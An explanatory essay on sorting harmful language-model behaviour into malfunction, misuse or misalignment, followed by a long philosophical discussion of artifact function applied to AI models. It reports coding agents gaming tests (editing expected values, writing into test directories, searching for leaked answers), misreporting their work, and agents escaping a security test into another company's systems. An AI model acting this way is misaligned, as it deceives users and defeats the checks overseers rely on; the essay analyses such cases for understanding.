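# Malfunction, misuse or misalignment: how to classify harmful behavior by language models

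## Three ways to classify a harmful output

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision. The models sometimes do harm by stating falsehoods, getting around the checks on their work, or giving dangerous help to people who ask for it. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers sort these harms into categories such as malfunction, misuse and misalignment. The choice of category affects who should fix the problem and who should pay for it.

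In an invented but ordinary case, a programmer at a small online shop asks a coding assistant to fix the software that calculates sales tax. The software comes with tests, short pieces of code that run it on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. One test keeps failing because the software returns $9 in tax on a $100 order instead of $8. After several attempts to fix the software, the assistant changes the expected figure in the test file from 8 to 9, runs the tests again and accurately reports that they all pass. The programmer releases the new version, and the shop overcharges its customers for a month.

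Real assistants behave this way. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems in an environment where an agent could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, explicitly gamed the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists a case in which an agent acknowledges a rule against modifying the tests, then writes a new file into the test directory anyway.

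The newest models seem to cheat less, but they still cheat sometimes. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Tentative November figures in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 10% on a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Fable sometimes cheated by misreporting its work, saying that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

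### Broken, wrongly used, or cheating

A colleague who hears about the tax software might say that the assistant is broken, because a coding assistant should repair code and this one left the fault in place and hid it. On this view, the remedy is to repair the assistant, which only the company that made it can do. The company is also responsible for the overcharged customers, much as a manufacturer is responsible for bad brakes.

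*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gives this verdict some support. Gui put models in a sealed environment where the answers to the problems could not leak. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, first in the project's history, then in the underlying version-control storage, then across the whole file system. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the behavior is a "learned shortcut" and "not a sign of intelligence", and that the models acquired it in training environments that did leak answers. If so, the fault lies in those environments, and they should be fixed first.

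The shop's insurer might instead blame the programmer, who let the assistant change the test files, trusted its report of the result and released the software without checking what had changed. On this view, someone used the assistant wrongly, the remedy is better practice, and the shop is responsible for the harm. Holloran (2026) describes a remedy of this sort in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*. Two of Holloran's coding agents made the same change on the same day and each reported passing tests, but both changes failed the project's automatic checks within minutes. Holloran responded by running exactly the checks that the server runs and requiring the literal summary line from the test run as proof. Neither habit would have prevented the shop's problem, since the doctored test really does pass. The programmer would have needed tests that the assistant could not edit.

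The programmer who asked for a repair and got a doctored test will probably say that the assistant cheated. People say this about agents, meaning things that act for reasons or in pursuit of aims, but not about a thermostat that gives false readings because its sensor is bad. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the language of agency in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 incidents in which AI agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions". METR scores each incident for overreach and for deception.

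If the assistant cheated, blocking one method may do little good, because the same aims could lead it to another. The remedy is to change its aims, or to monitor it and restrict its access, as one would with an employee caught falsifying the accounts. Responsibility is harder to assign. The assistant has no money to repay the customers, so the company or the shop must pay even if the assistant is to blame.

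People assign blame differently depending on how a case is described. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people in Britain and the United States one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen the method, they gave the AI 74 and the user 50. The ratings were almost the same in a third version, in which the AI also chose the goal.

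In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause of the harm as the AI. Their ratings of the user fell, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. These reactions to short written stories show where people put blame, which may differ from where it belongs, but juries and newspaper readers start from similar reactions.

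More than one verdict can be true of the same event. The training may have favored doctored tests, and the programmer may also have been careless. But each verdict needs its own evidence. Training records help show what the training favored, and the programmer's instructions and permissions help show whether the programmer was careless. A charge of cheating also needs some account of what the assistant was trying to achieve.

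### How developers make a language model

Any claim about the assistant's faults or aims depends on how the assistant came to behave as it does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes that process in stages.

The model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations. The strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights, which determine the output for a given input. The weights are learned in training rather than set by hand. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, which predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After an error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base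 model, which can continue almost any kind of text, sound or unsound.

Developers then refine the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, called a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The term "reward" does not imply that the model enjoys anything.

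Sometimes the score comes from people's ratings of the model's answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program that checks the result instead. In the software training that Gui describes, the model gets the reward if a suite of tests passes. The algorithm strengthens whatever behavior led to the score, including copying an answer or doctoring a test if that earned it.

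A model on its own only produces text, so developers surround it with other software to make a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. An agent is a system of this kind that can take actions. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model plans, a memory holds the context, and tools let the model search, run programs or change files. The agents tested in the paper work in a loop. The model writes its reasoning and names a tool, then the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In the tax case, the agent would have used this loop to read the code, edit it, run the tests, edit a test and write the report.

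The assistant's fault is harder to locate than a fault in ordinary software, where an engineer can usually find the line that a programmer got wrong. The assistant's developer wrote a training procedure and chose the data and rewards, but no one wrote an instruction to change the 8 to a 9.

### Hallucination, specification gaming and harmful compliance

Three kinds of harmful behavior raise most of the difficulties in choosing a verdict.

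Hallucination is the usual name for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. An invented court case with a plausible name and date is a familiar example. Bengio and colleagues give another example, in which a model answers a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The correct answer is coffee beans, but the model said it was a sugar cube and defended that answer line by line, explaining that a sugar cube is white but looks dark once it is in the coffee.

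In specification gaming, a model meets the literal measure of success but defeats its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking when the measure is a training reward, though many use that name for any gaming of a test. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, but the new version no longer stored data. It still passed its tests because the test data followed a predictable pattern, which let it calculate each expected answer on request. The written requirements did not include keeping the data that users put into the database.

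*SpecBench* (2026) turns the idea into a measurement, with two sets of tests for each programming task. The agent works against one set and never sees the other, which checks the program in realistic use. If s_val is the share of the first set that the finished program passes and s_test the share of the second, the reward hacking gap is

Δ = s_val − s_test.

A program that passes every test in the first set and 60% of the second has a gap of 40 percentage points. Among the worst results (the 90th percentile), the gap grew by 27 points for every tenfold increase in code length. A gap alone does not prove gaming, since a program written in good faith can also fail on cases its author did not foresee.

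Harmful compliance means that a model carries out a harmful request. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user who feels betrayed by a friend asks for a tutorial on making a petrol bomb, and the agent understands the request correctly and begins to supply one.

The sentence "all tests pass" could come from any of these behaviors, so the output alone is not enough to classify it. In the tax case, the assistant wrote it after gaming the specification. If the assistant had never run the tests, the sentence would have been a hallucination, or perhaps a lie. If a manager had told the assistant to make the failing test go away, writing it would have been part of harmful compliance.

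### What "misalignment" can mean

Many researchers would call the doctored test a case of misalignment, a word that can support more than one of the verdicts.

The term "misalignment" can describe a training process that did not produce what the developer intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, traces misalignment to two sources. The paper defines the first, specification gaming, as the result of a flaw in the developer's specification, such as a reward that favors something the developer did not want. In the second, goal misgeneralization, the specification fits more than one goal, and the system learns an unintended one that matches the training data but leads to unintended behavior in new situations.

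*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates misgeneralization with a video game. Researchers rewarded an AI player only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the player ignored it and ran to the end. One can describe this failure entirely in manufacturing terms, because the training data did not separate collecting the coin from reaching the end, so training reinforced the wrong pattern.

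"Misaligned" can also describe an agent with the wrong aims. In this sense, the same player wants to reach the end of the level and does not care about coins. The philosophical literature leans this way without agreeing on the details. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the term to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, while Joe Carlsmith applies it to unintended behavior that arises from problems with a system's objectives. The manufacturing story fits "it is broken", and the story about wants fits "it cheated". Evidence for the first is much easier to get, because checking the training levels is enough to show that the coin never moved, while showing that the player wants anything takes much more.

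Loose uses of "misalignment" also make classification harder. Chen and colleagues complain that some studies apply the term to the results of malicious inputs or deliberate tampering, which are plainly misuse. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to inferring misalignment from a bad outcome, because almost any harm can be called "unintended" after the event, and "misalignment" then becomes a catch-all for failure.

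Even careful reports can leave unclear what they mean by "misaligned". In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which compares the actions with the task but doesn't describe the models' aims. According to Großmann, METR called the event a "misalignment incident". One agent had written that the attack was out of scope and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". That looks more like a decision than a defect, but "misalignment incident" could describe either.

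The term "misaligned" is most useful when it is limited to models that pursue aims other than those their developers intended. A harmful output can be evidence of misalignment in this sense, but is not enough to establish it.

### The order of the questions

Großmann's remedy for the catch-all is to specify the target before anyone sees the outcome. The same step should come first with the doctored test, because nobody can call the assistant broken without knowing what it is for. The shop wanted working software, but the developer's training may have rewarded passing tests. Philosophers disagree about whether an artifact's function comes from its history, its maker's intentions or the work it does now, and what the assistant is for could depend on which of them is right.

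Whether the assistant failed depends on its function. It succeeded if its job was to make the tests pass, but failed if its job was to produce working software. If it failed, it matters whether something went wrong on this occasion or whether every copy of the assistant would have done the same.

For some failures, it is also unclear whether the model could ever have succeeded. Suppose a company sells a model as a source that is never wrong, and that no language model can meet that standard. Each false answer then looks like a breakdown, even though the model could never have worked as advertised.

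We can judge whether the programmer misused the model only after we know the model's function, because misuse depends on what a tool is for and what its users are allowed to do with it.

The most disputed question is whether the edit was the assistant's own act, and it can be answered last. A company can withdraw a faulty product, and a shop can stop its programmers from releasing unchecked code, before anyone settles whether the assistant meant to deceive.

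## How to establish what an artifact is for

To call the shop's coding assistant broken is to say that it failed to do something it was supposed to do. Many of an artifact's effects are not things it is supposed to do. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of a laptop fan, which makes a regular noise and also cools the computer. The fan needs repair if it stops cooling, but not if it stops making noise. Saying that an artifact malfunctioned therefore requires a standard that it could fail to meet. Philosophers call what an item is supposed to do its proper function, and they disagree about where that function comes from even for their usual examples, such as can openers, dinner plates and hearts.

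### Why present capacities are not enough

We cannot establish what an artifact is for just by looking at what it can do, because a broken artifact cannot do what it is for. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) describes a can opener that will not open a can however hard anyone forces it. It is still a can opener, or there would be nothing wrong with it. But a list of its present capacities would not include opening cans, and nothing on the list would make it a defective can opener rather than a working paperweight.

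Millikan thinks that the broken can opener's resemblance to working ones is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to count as a can opener. A piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on an entirely new principle may look unlike any earlier one. Typical performance is no better as a standard, because attracting a mate is what mating displays are for even if most of them fail to do it.

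Robert Cummins's theory of function, published in 1975, bases function on present capacities. It explains the complicated things a system can do by the simpler things its parts can do, and each part's contribution is its function in that system. A heart has the function of pumping because its pumping explains how the blood circulates. By the same reasoning, clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, but clouds have no purpose, and a cloud that passes over without raining has not malfunctioned. On this theory, a heart too diseased to pump would lack the function of pumping. MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, reports that most critics think Cummins dismisses malfunction altogether, though Cummins disputed this in correspondence.

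Someone also has to choose which of an artifact's capacities to explain. A washing machine cleans clothes, warms the room and rattles the dishes in the cupboard. Millikan points out in *Biofunctions* that nothing in the machine itself determines which of these capacities matters. The machine's circuit diagram does set a standard, but it shows how the designer meant the machine to work, which may differ from how it works now.

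An artifact's present capacities do not establish what it is for, even if we count only those it has under normal conditions. A desk lamp lights up when someone presses the switch, but not underwater, so we would have to say which conditions are normal. Defining them as the conditions in which the lamp works properly is circular, because "properly" is the word that needs explaining. Defining them as average conditions can give the wrong result. Millikan remarks that if someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the main thing the remaining mouse would be disposed to do under "normal" conditions would be to explode.

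### Functions from a history of copying

Millikan holds that the standard comes from the past. Her theory covers hearts, words and customs as well as tools. Its central definitions appear in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, which MacIntyre quotes at length.

The theory begins with reproduction, meaning copying. One item is a reproduction of another if they share a property and the process that links them would also have passed on a difference in that property. A photocopy has the same text as the original, and a different word on the original would have produced a different word on the copy. Two pebbles that happen to have the same shape are not reproductions of each other, because no such process links them.

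Items copied from the same original form a family. Millikan also allows families whose members are not copies of each other. Your heart is not a copy of your mother's heart, but the genes that directed its growth are copies of hers. Many factory goods are similar, since a mold or press shapes each one and none is copied from another.

The next step is selection for an effect. Suppose that an item m belongs to a family of this kind, whose members share a character C. Then m has F as a direct proper function if and only if:

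1. some of m's ancestors performed F;
2. partly because C caused F in those ancestors, C correlated positively with F across a set of items that included the ancestors and also things without C;
3. this correlation helps to explain why m exists, either because it led directly to the copying of m or because it explains why the family spread.

An ordinary can opener with a toothed wheel has the function of opening cans. Earlier openers of this type opened cans, so the first condition holds. Gadgets with the wheel opened more cans than gadgets without it, so customers bought them and factories made more, including the one in your kitchen drawer. The openers also clink, but clinking is not a function, because nobody made more of them for the clinking. None of the conditions concerns what the opener in your drawer can do, so even if its wheel has been stuck since it left the factory, it still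 has the function of opening cans but fails to perform it.

Millikan can now explain normal conditions without circularity. They are the conditions that held when an item's ancestors performed the function, and that help to explain how they performed it. Such conditions can be rare. Very few sperm ever meet an egg, but the presence of an egg is still a normal condition for sperm to perform their function.

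An item can fail because it is malformed, like a lamp with a broken wire, or because it lacks the conditions it needs, like a lamp during a power cut. In the second case, Millikan writes, the item fails "through no abnormality" of its own.

If function depends on history, then an exact double of you, formed by accident from scattered molecules, would have a heart that pumped but had no function, because it had no ancestors. Millikan accepts this consequence, though many people find it absurd. She replies that her definition resembles the definition of water as H2O. It identifies what underlies the things we say have purposes, and does not try to capture everything people would be inclined to say. People who know what the word "gold" means can still mistake fool's gold for gold. This is a fair reply about hearts and hammers, which all have histories, but it does not explain how the first can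 opener, which had no predecessors, could have a function.

### Functions from a maker

The first can opener had no direct proper function, because there were no earlier can openers for it to be copied from. Millikan says such an item can still have a derived proper function, which it gets from whatever produced it.

Millikan's favorite example is a chameleon that settles on a surface of some unusual brown and turns the same shade. Perhaps no chameleon has ever been that color before, so the color itself has no history of selection. The mechanism that rearranges the pigment in the skin does have one. Its direct proper function is to make the skin match whatever is underneath, which here means turning it this brown. The new color gets its function, hiding the chameleon, from the mechanism that produced it. Millikan compares such mechanisms to an adding machine, which may show a different number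 every time but always performs the same operation.

On Millikan's theory, human intentions work in much the same way. People have evolved capacities for forming purposes and acting on them, and the proper function of an intention is to bring about what the person intends. Someone who sets out to make a can opener therefore makes a thing with the derived proper function of opening cans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, this holds even if the device works in a completely new way or does not work at all. Millikan recalls Christopher Robin saying of the train brake he had made, "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet." She explains that the remark is funny because he calls the brake very good, not because he calls it a brake.

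In *Biofunctions*, Millikan describes derived functions as fragments of older functions operating in new circumstances, and denies that they are a second theory added to deal with awkward cases. Roloff defends her in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, arguing that a common objection about new traits rests on a misunderstanding of these notions.

Many tools have functions from both sources. A carpenter's hammer has a direct proper function because people copied earlier hammers that drove nails well, and a derived one because its maker intended it to drive nails. The two functions usually coincide, but they can conflict. In the 1984 book, Millikan treats a particular user's purpose as separate from both, because it belongs to the user's behavior and not to the tool. Using a hammer to prop open a door for an afternoon therefore doesn't make that the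 hammer's function.

### Preston's plates

Beth Preston, in "Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?" (1998), argued for a different combination that keeps Millikan's direct proper functions, drops the derived ones and adds Cummins's functions, which she calls system functions. She developed the theory further in a 2013 book. It is a form of pluralism, the view that artifacts have functions of more than one kind.

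The proper function of a plate is to hold food, since people have kept making plates because earlier ones held food well. But a plate can also catch water under a potted plant, and a stack of plates can press water out of tofu. These are system functions, which a plate has because of the part it plays in someone's arrangement, whatever its history. The proper function helps explain why plates exist, while the system function of a plate under a plant helps explain how the windowsill stays dry.

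The distinction between an artifact's proper function and its other uses affects what counts as a malfunction. A plate so warped that food slides off it is defective, but one that is just too flat to catch the water from a flowerpot is not, even though it makes a poor saucer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article says that "malfunction" seems the right word only when an artifact fails at its proper function. It also notes that people often put artifacts to other uses, which is rare with biological traits.

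A system function can become a proper function. When people hang up old plastic soda bottles as bird feeders, feeding birds is only a system function of those bottles. If a factory then starts to make such bottles because the earlier ones fed birds well, feeding birds becomes the proper function of the new bottles.

Makers' intentions play a part in this copying, but in Preston's view they don't independently determine what an artifact is for. People who grow up among plates learn to want plates and to make them. Someone can intend to put a plate under a potted plant only in a society that has both. Preston concludes that purposes and proper functions come out of the same social process, and that it makes no sense to ask which came first.

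*Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* (2024) describes a commercial version of this view, held by Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson. On their account, a product has the proper function F if and only if products of its kind exist now because their predecessors recently met a need or want in the marketplace by performing F. They treat the designer's intentions as irrelevant.

### Noses, eyeglasses and Millikan's reply

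Preston's case against derived functions, as MacIntyre reconstructs it, starts from things that have come to serve a use they were not selected for. Preston said Millikan had loosened her theory to cover these, so that a thing could get a derived proper function merely because some device with a function made use of it. Eyeglasses, for example, have the function of correcting sight, and they use the nose to do it. Holding up eyeglasses would then be a proper function of noses, and a nose that could not hold them up would presumably be defective. Preston argued that if Millikan tightened the theory again, it would miss most of the functions of artifacts, because people are always finding new uses for old things. Preston thought it better to treat those functions as system functions.

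Millikan replied in "Wings, Spoons, Pills, and Quills" (1999). She called herself a "staunch pluralist" who had always accepted both kinds of function, and wrote that Preston had misread her, because the looser functions were never supposed to be proper functions. She also argued that Preston had paid too much attention to users, since artifacts get their derived proper functions from their makers. As MacIntyre points out, this means an artifact has such a function even if nobody ever uses it.

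Millikan had her own objection to system functions, which was that someone must decide what belongs to a system before anyone can say what a part contributes to it. In biology, she argued, only proper functions can set that boundary without being arbitrary. She was somewhat more optimistic later, in *Biofunctions*, which draws on the 1999 paper. MacIntyre thinks the problem is easier for artifacts, because we often have the designs. That helps Preston less than it might, since a design records what somebody intended. She could instead follow Cummins and let whoever is giving the explanation choose the system. System functions would then set no standard of failure, but proper functions already set one in her theory.

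If Millikan is right about the misreading, the problem of the noses is resolved, but the main disagreement remains. Both philosophers accept that human purposes have a history. They disagree about whether a purpose can set a standard for a new object before any object of its type has succeeded.

### Prototypes that never work

The disagreement matters most for prototypes. Preston, whom Koslicki cites, uses the word for the first full-size example of a type or design. Many prototypes involve little that is new. The difficult ones are meant to do something no artifact has done before, or to do an old job in a new way, but do not work. They have no ancestors from which to inherit a function, and because they do not work, they do not play the intended causal role either.

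The simplest solution is that the designer's intention is enough to give an artifact its function. Karen Neander holds this view of artifacts, although she explains biological functions by natural selection. A wing gets its function through a long history of reproduction, but a designer has foresight and can select a device for an effect they only hope it will have. John Searle extends the idea to groups. Gold ingots and bitcoin have almost nothing physical in common, but both can serve as money because people collectively accept them as money. This intentionalist view is close to how people talk about the things they make, and it directly gives the failed prototype a function.

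Basing function on intentions causes problems in other cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone pounds in a nail with the heel of a shoe, and on this view the heel immediately has the function of pounding nails. That makes it hard to separate what a thing is for from what somebody happens to be doing with it. Artiga adds that a thing may seem to have a function nobody intended. A totem pole can strengthen a tribe's sense of identity even if nobody in the tribe consciously intends it to.

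In 2003, Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes argued that intentions help determine what an artifact is for. They listed four things that a theory of artifact function should do, and argued that theories based on reproduction without intentions cannot do the fourth. They believed their own theory could do all four. In it, an artifact's function depends on the designer's plan for using it and on good reasons to think that the plan will work.

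Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replied that intentionalist theories, including theirs, fail the first requirement. If neither sort of theory can meet all the requirements, the list may well be inconsistent, and one requirement has to be dropped. Preston would drop the fourth, because doing so preserves the social side of artifact function. According to Artiga, she is drawn to the idea that a thing can have a function it has never been able to perform, and rejects it only because no theory can accommodate everything. She accepts that a failed novel prototype has no proper function.

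That is easier to accept than it may sound, because Preston can still say what the inventor was trying to do and that the attempt failed. She denies only that the object fell short of a standard of its own. The same answer is much less plausible for fertility talismans, which people keep reproducing for a purpose none of them can serve.

Artiga seeks a middle way by requiring both a history and an intention for a paradigm case of artifact function. Things of that type must have been reproduced partly because they did the job, and some agent in control must design, produce or use this one to do it. A failed prototype has only the intention, so it falls short of a paradigm case. Artiga also objects that Preston's theory posits too many functions, since a working hammer would have the function of driving nails twice, once from its history and once from what it contributes now.

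### One can opener under four theories

Suppose an engineer builds a device to open cans with sound, by shaking the lid until the seam gives way. Nobody has made one before, and this one has never opened a can. It sits on a pile of letters on the engineer's desk.

| Theory | Is the device for opening cans? | Has the device failed at its function? |
|---|---|---|
| Neander and Searle | Yes, because the engineer designed it for that | Yes |
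| Millikan | Yes, as a derived proper function | Yes |
| Preston | No, it has no proper function, though it has the system function of holding down letters | No, though the engineer's plan failed |
| Cummins | No, at present it holds down letters | No |

Neander and Millikan agree here, but they would disagree if a visitor tried to knock in a nail with the device and failed because the casing was too light. If a user's intention is enough to create a function, the device has failed at both opening cans and knocking in nails. On Millikan's theory, it has failed only at opening cans, because knocking in the nail was the visitor's purpose and never became the device's function.

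Now suppose that the engineer gets a second version to work, and a factory sells thousands of copies because they open cans. One customer's copy doesn't work when it comes out of the box. Neander, Millikan and Preston can all say that this copy is supposed to open cans and fails to. Cummins's theory is the only one on which it still has no function to fail at. On Preston's theory, however, the later success doesn't give the original prototype a direct proper function, because such functions come from ancestors, not from descendants.

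The theories disagree again if the device becomes popular for some other reason. Suppose that the sound never opens a can but turns out to be very good at loosening stuck jar lids. Customers buy it for that and the factory makes more because it sells, but the engineer, who still designs every model, keeps trying to make a can opener. After a few years, the device has a history of loosening jar lids. Under Preston's theory, that is now its proper function, and a copy that loosens lids works as it should. For Neander, it is a can opener that has never worked. Under Millikan's theory, the same copy has two proper functions, one from its history and one from the engineer's intention, and it performs the first but not the second.

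## How to establish what a language model is for

The shop's coding assistant has a more complicated history than a can opener. Its developer trained a network to predict text, trained it again to earn rewards, published a document about how it should behave, and sold it as the successor to models that customers already liked. Each step suggests a different answer to what the assistant is for. The answers conflict in the case of the doctored test, but they usually agree, because an assistant that really repairs the tax software also passes the tests, pleases the programmer and keeps the shop subscribed.

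### Five candidate functions

The most modest view is that a language model is for predicting the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights only to improve these predictions. If prediction is the model's only purpose, the truth of its output has no bearing on whether it works. Such a model does better by continuing a flat-earth pamphlet with more flat-earth claims than by correcting it.

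Reinforcement learning from human feedback suggests a different function. The scores used in this training often come from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict people's ratings. Judged by this history, the language model is for producing whatever the raters or the reward model score highly.

For code and mathematics, where a program often scores the answers, the candidate purpose is to produce answers that pass a correctness check. This purpose is the most favorable to the shop's assistant, because all of its tests passed.

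Developers also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the Model Spec gives a clearer view of what the company is aiming for when it trains and evaluates new versions of ChatGPT. Such a document is the nearest thing to an engineer's statement that a device is for opening cans, and it meets Großmann's demand for a target that exists before the outcome. But agreement with the Model Spec is only one of the things OpenAI considers when it chooses rewards for training. It also considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

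A model also belongs to a line of products. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o during the model's first year in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Developers build on the models that people use and pay for, and drop the ones nobody wants. On this evidence, the purpose of a coding assistant is to do what made earlier coding assistants worth keeping, which was presumably writing working software.

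The table applies Millikan's and Preston's definitions to the five candidates.

| Candidate function | Millikan | Preston |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | Direct, if training is a form of selection | System function |
| Scoring highly with raters or reward models | Direct, if training is a form of selection | System function |
| Passing a check of correctness | Direct, if training is a form of selection | System function |
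| Following the developer's specification | Derived from the developer's intention | No function, only a plan |
| Doing what led people to keep, buy and copy earlier models | Direct | Proper function |

None of these candidates mentions sales tax. The assistant got the job of repairing the tax software from the programmer's request, which may play the same role as the surface under Millikan's chameleon. If developers train and sell assistants to do what users ask, then the request gives the assistant the derived function of repairing the software. The programmer's purpose then sets a standard for the assistant itself, whereas propping a door open with a hammer sets no such standard for the hammer. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) similarly argues that a prompt containing worked examples can set a temporary standard of success for the text that follows.

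### Play-Doh, WD-40 and personal advice

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a language model is for answering questions, giving advice and telling jokes as well as for predicting words. They consider it arbitrary to stop at calling the model "just" a next-token predictor, as some people do. Everything the model does is arithmetic, so one could go further and call it a number cruncher. Nobody does, because the training aimed at predicting words, but by the same reasoning the model is also for the tasks that later training aims at.

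Grzankowski and colleagues compare language models with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colors and molds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was a formula for driving water out of machine parts, and many people use it as a lubricant. The researchers deny that it is a lubricant, because they see little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to lubricate better. They think fine-tuned models resemble Play-Doh, since developers have reworked the models for new uses.

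Under Preston's theory, by contrast, lubricating is a proper function of WD-40 if the manufacturer keeps making it because earlier cans lubricated well, even if the formula never changes. The redesign of Play-Doh is good evidence that the new use had begun to guide production, but sales could also be evidence of that.

The two tests matter for uses that developers did not plan. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. At that point, personal advice was a use of ChatGPT but not yet one of its purposes. OpenAI then promised to make this use a more meaningful part of its safety work. A company that trains and tests its models for personal advice is close to making advice one of their purposes.

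### Functions directed at the world

A chatbot that gives a false but convincing answer has failed only if it was supposed to get the facts right. Philosophers disagree about whether training can give a model such a function. Most approach the question by asking whether a model's internal patterns of activity represent anything beyond text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from its ultimate functions, which are the broader jobs it does by predicting them. They argue that fine-tuning can give a model an ultimate function that depends on facts about the world. When developers tell raters to prefer truthful answers, training strengthens the internal states that help the model answer correctly, and those states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. A false answer is then a failure even if the model gives false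 answers often, just as a prey animal's alarm response still has the function of detecting predators even if it often responds to nothing.

More tentatively, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that pretraining can sometimes do the same. It reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. From the model's internal states, they could tell whether each square was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered those states, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Tracking the board had helped the model predict the moves. However, Othello has fixed rules, unlike most conversation.

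Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either stage of training is enough. A model could learn to predict an invented language whose words referred to nothing, so success at prediction requires no connection to the world. Grindrod also considers fine-tuning too marginal to make the difference, because pretraining accounts for most of what makes the models impressive. That second claim is weaker now, because fine-tuning has become more and more central to what models can do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper. A small change can also have a large effect on function. For example, cutting a blank key removes very little metal but determines which lock the key is for.

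*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, raises a harder problem. It accepts that fine-tuning changes what a model represents, but argues that the model comes to represent human beliefs, as people express them in texts and ratings, rather than the world. If most raters think Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will mark down "Canberra", and training will make the model less likely to give the right answer. Two other philosophers reach related conclusions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that a model's history of selection is linked to the world through the human raters. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed.

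When raters know the right answer, a model earns the same reward for telling the truth as for agreeing with them, so those cases cannot show which one the training selected for. The same problem arises in theories of animal minds. A toad's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and evolution favored it because this helped toads catch flies. A toad that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the system is for detecting flies, but not if it is for detecting small, dark, moving things. Cameron Buckner argues that in theories based on history, there is a persistent tension between settling exactly what a state represents and leaving room for error. Buckner proposes looking instead at the agent's own ability to detect its mistakes.

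The training record can still narrow down what a model is for. Developers can look for questions the raters got wrong and see which answers training reinforced. When a program runs the model's code and scores the result, the reward depends on what the code does rather than what anyone believes about it, but only for the behavior the program checks.

A model's tasks also matter. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that a match between a model's internal states and the world counts as representation only if the model uses that match to succeed at some task. A model confined to text seems to have only textual tasks. The shop's assistant is less confined because it runs programs and changes files.

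### One set of weights

All these arguments treat training as a kind of selection. An obvious objection is that natural selection works on a population of organisms, some of which leave more descendants than others, while gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights of one network. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a single simple pattern in the changes to the weights recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning. That looks more like a single change to one network than competition among many.

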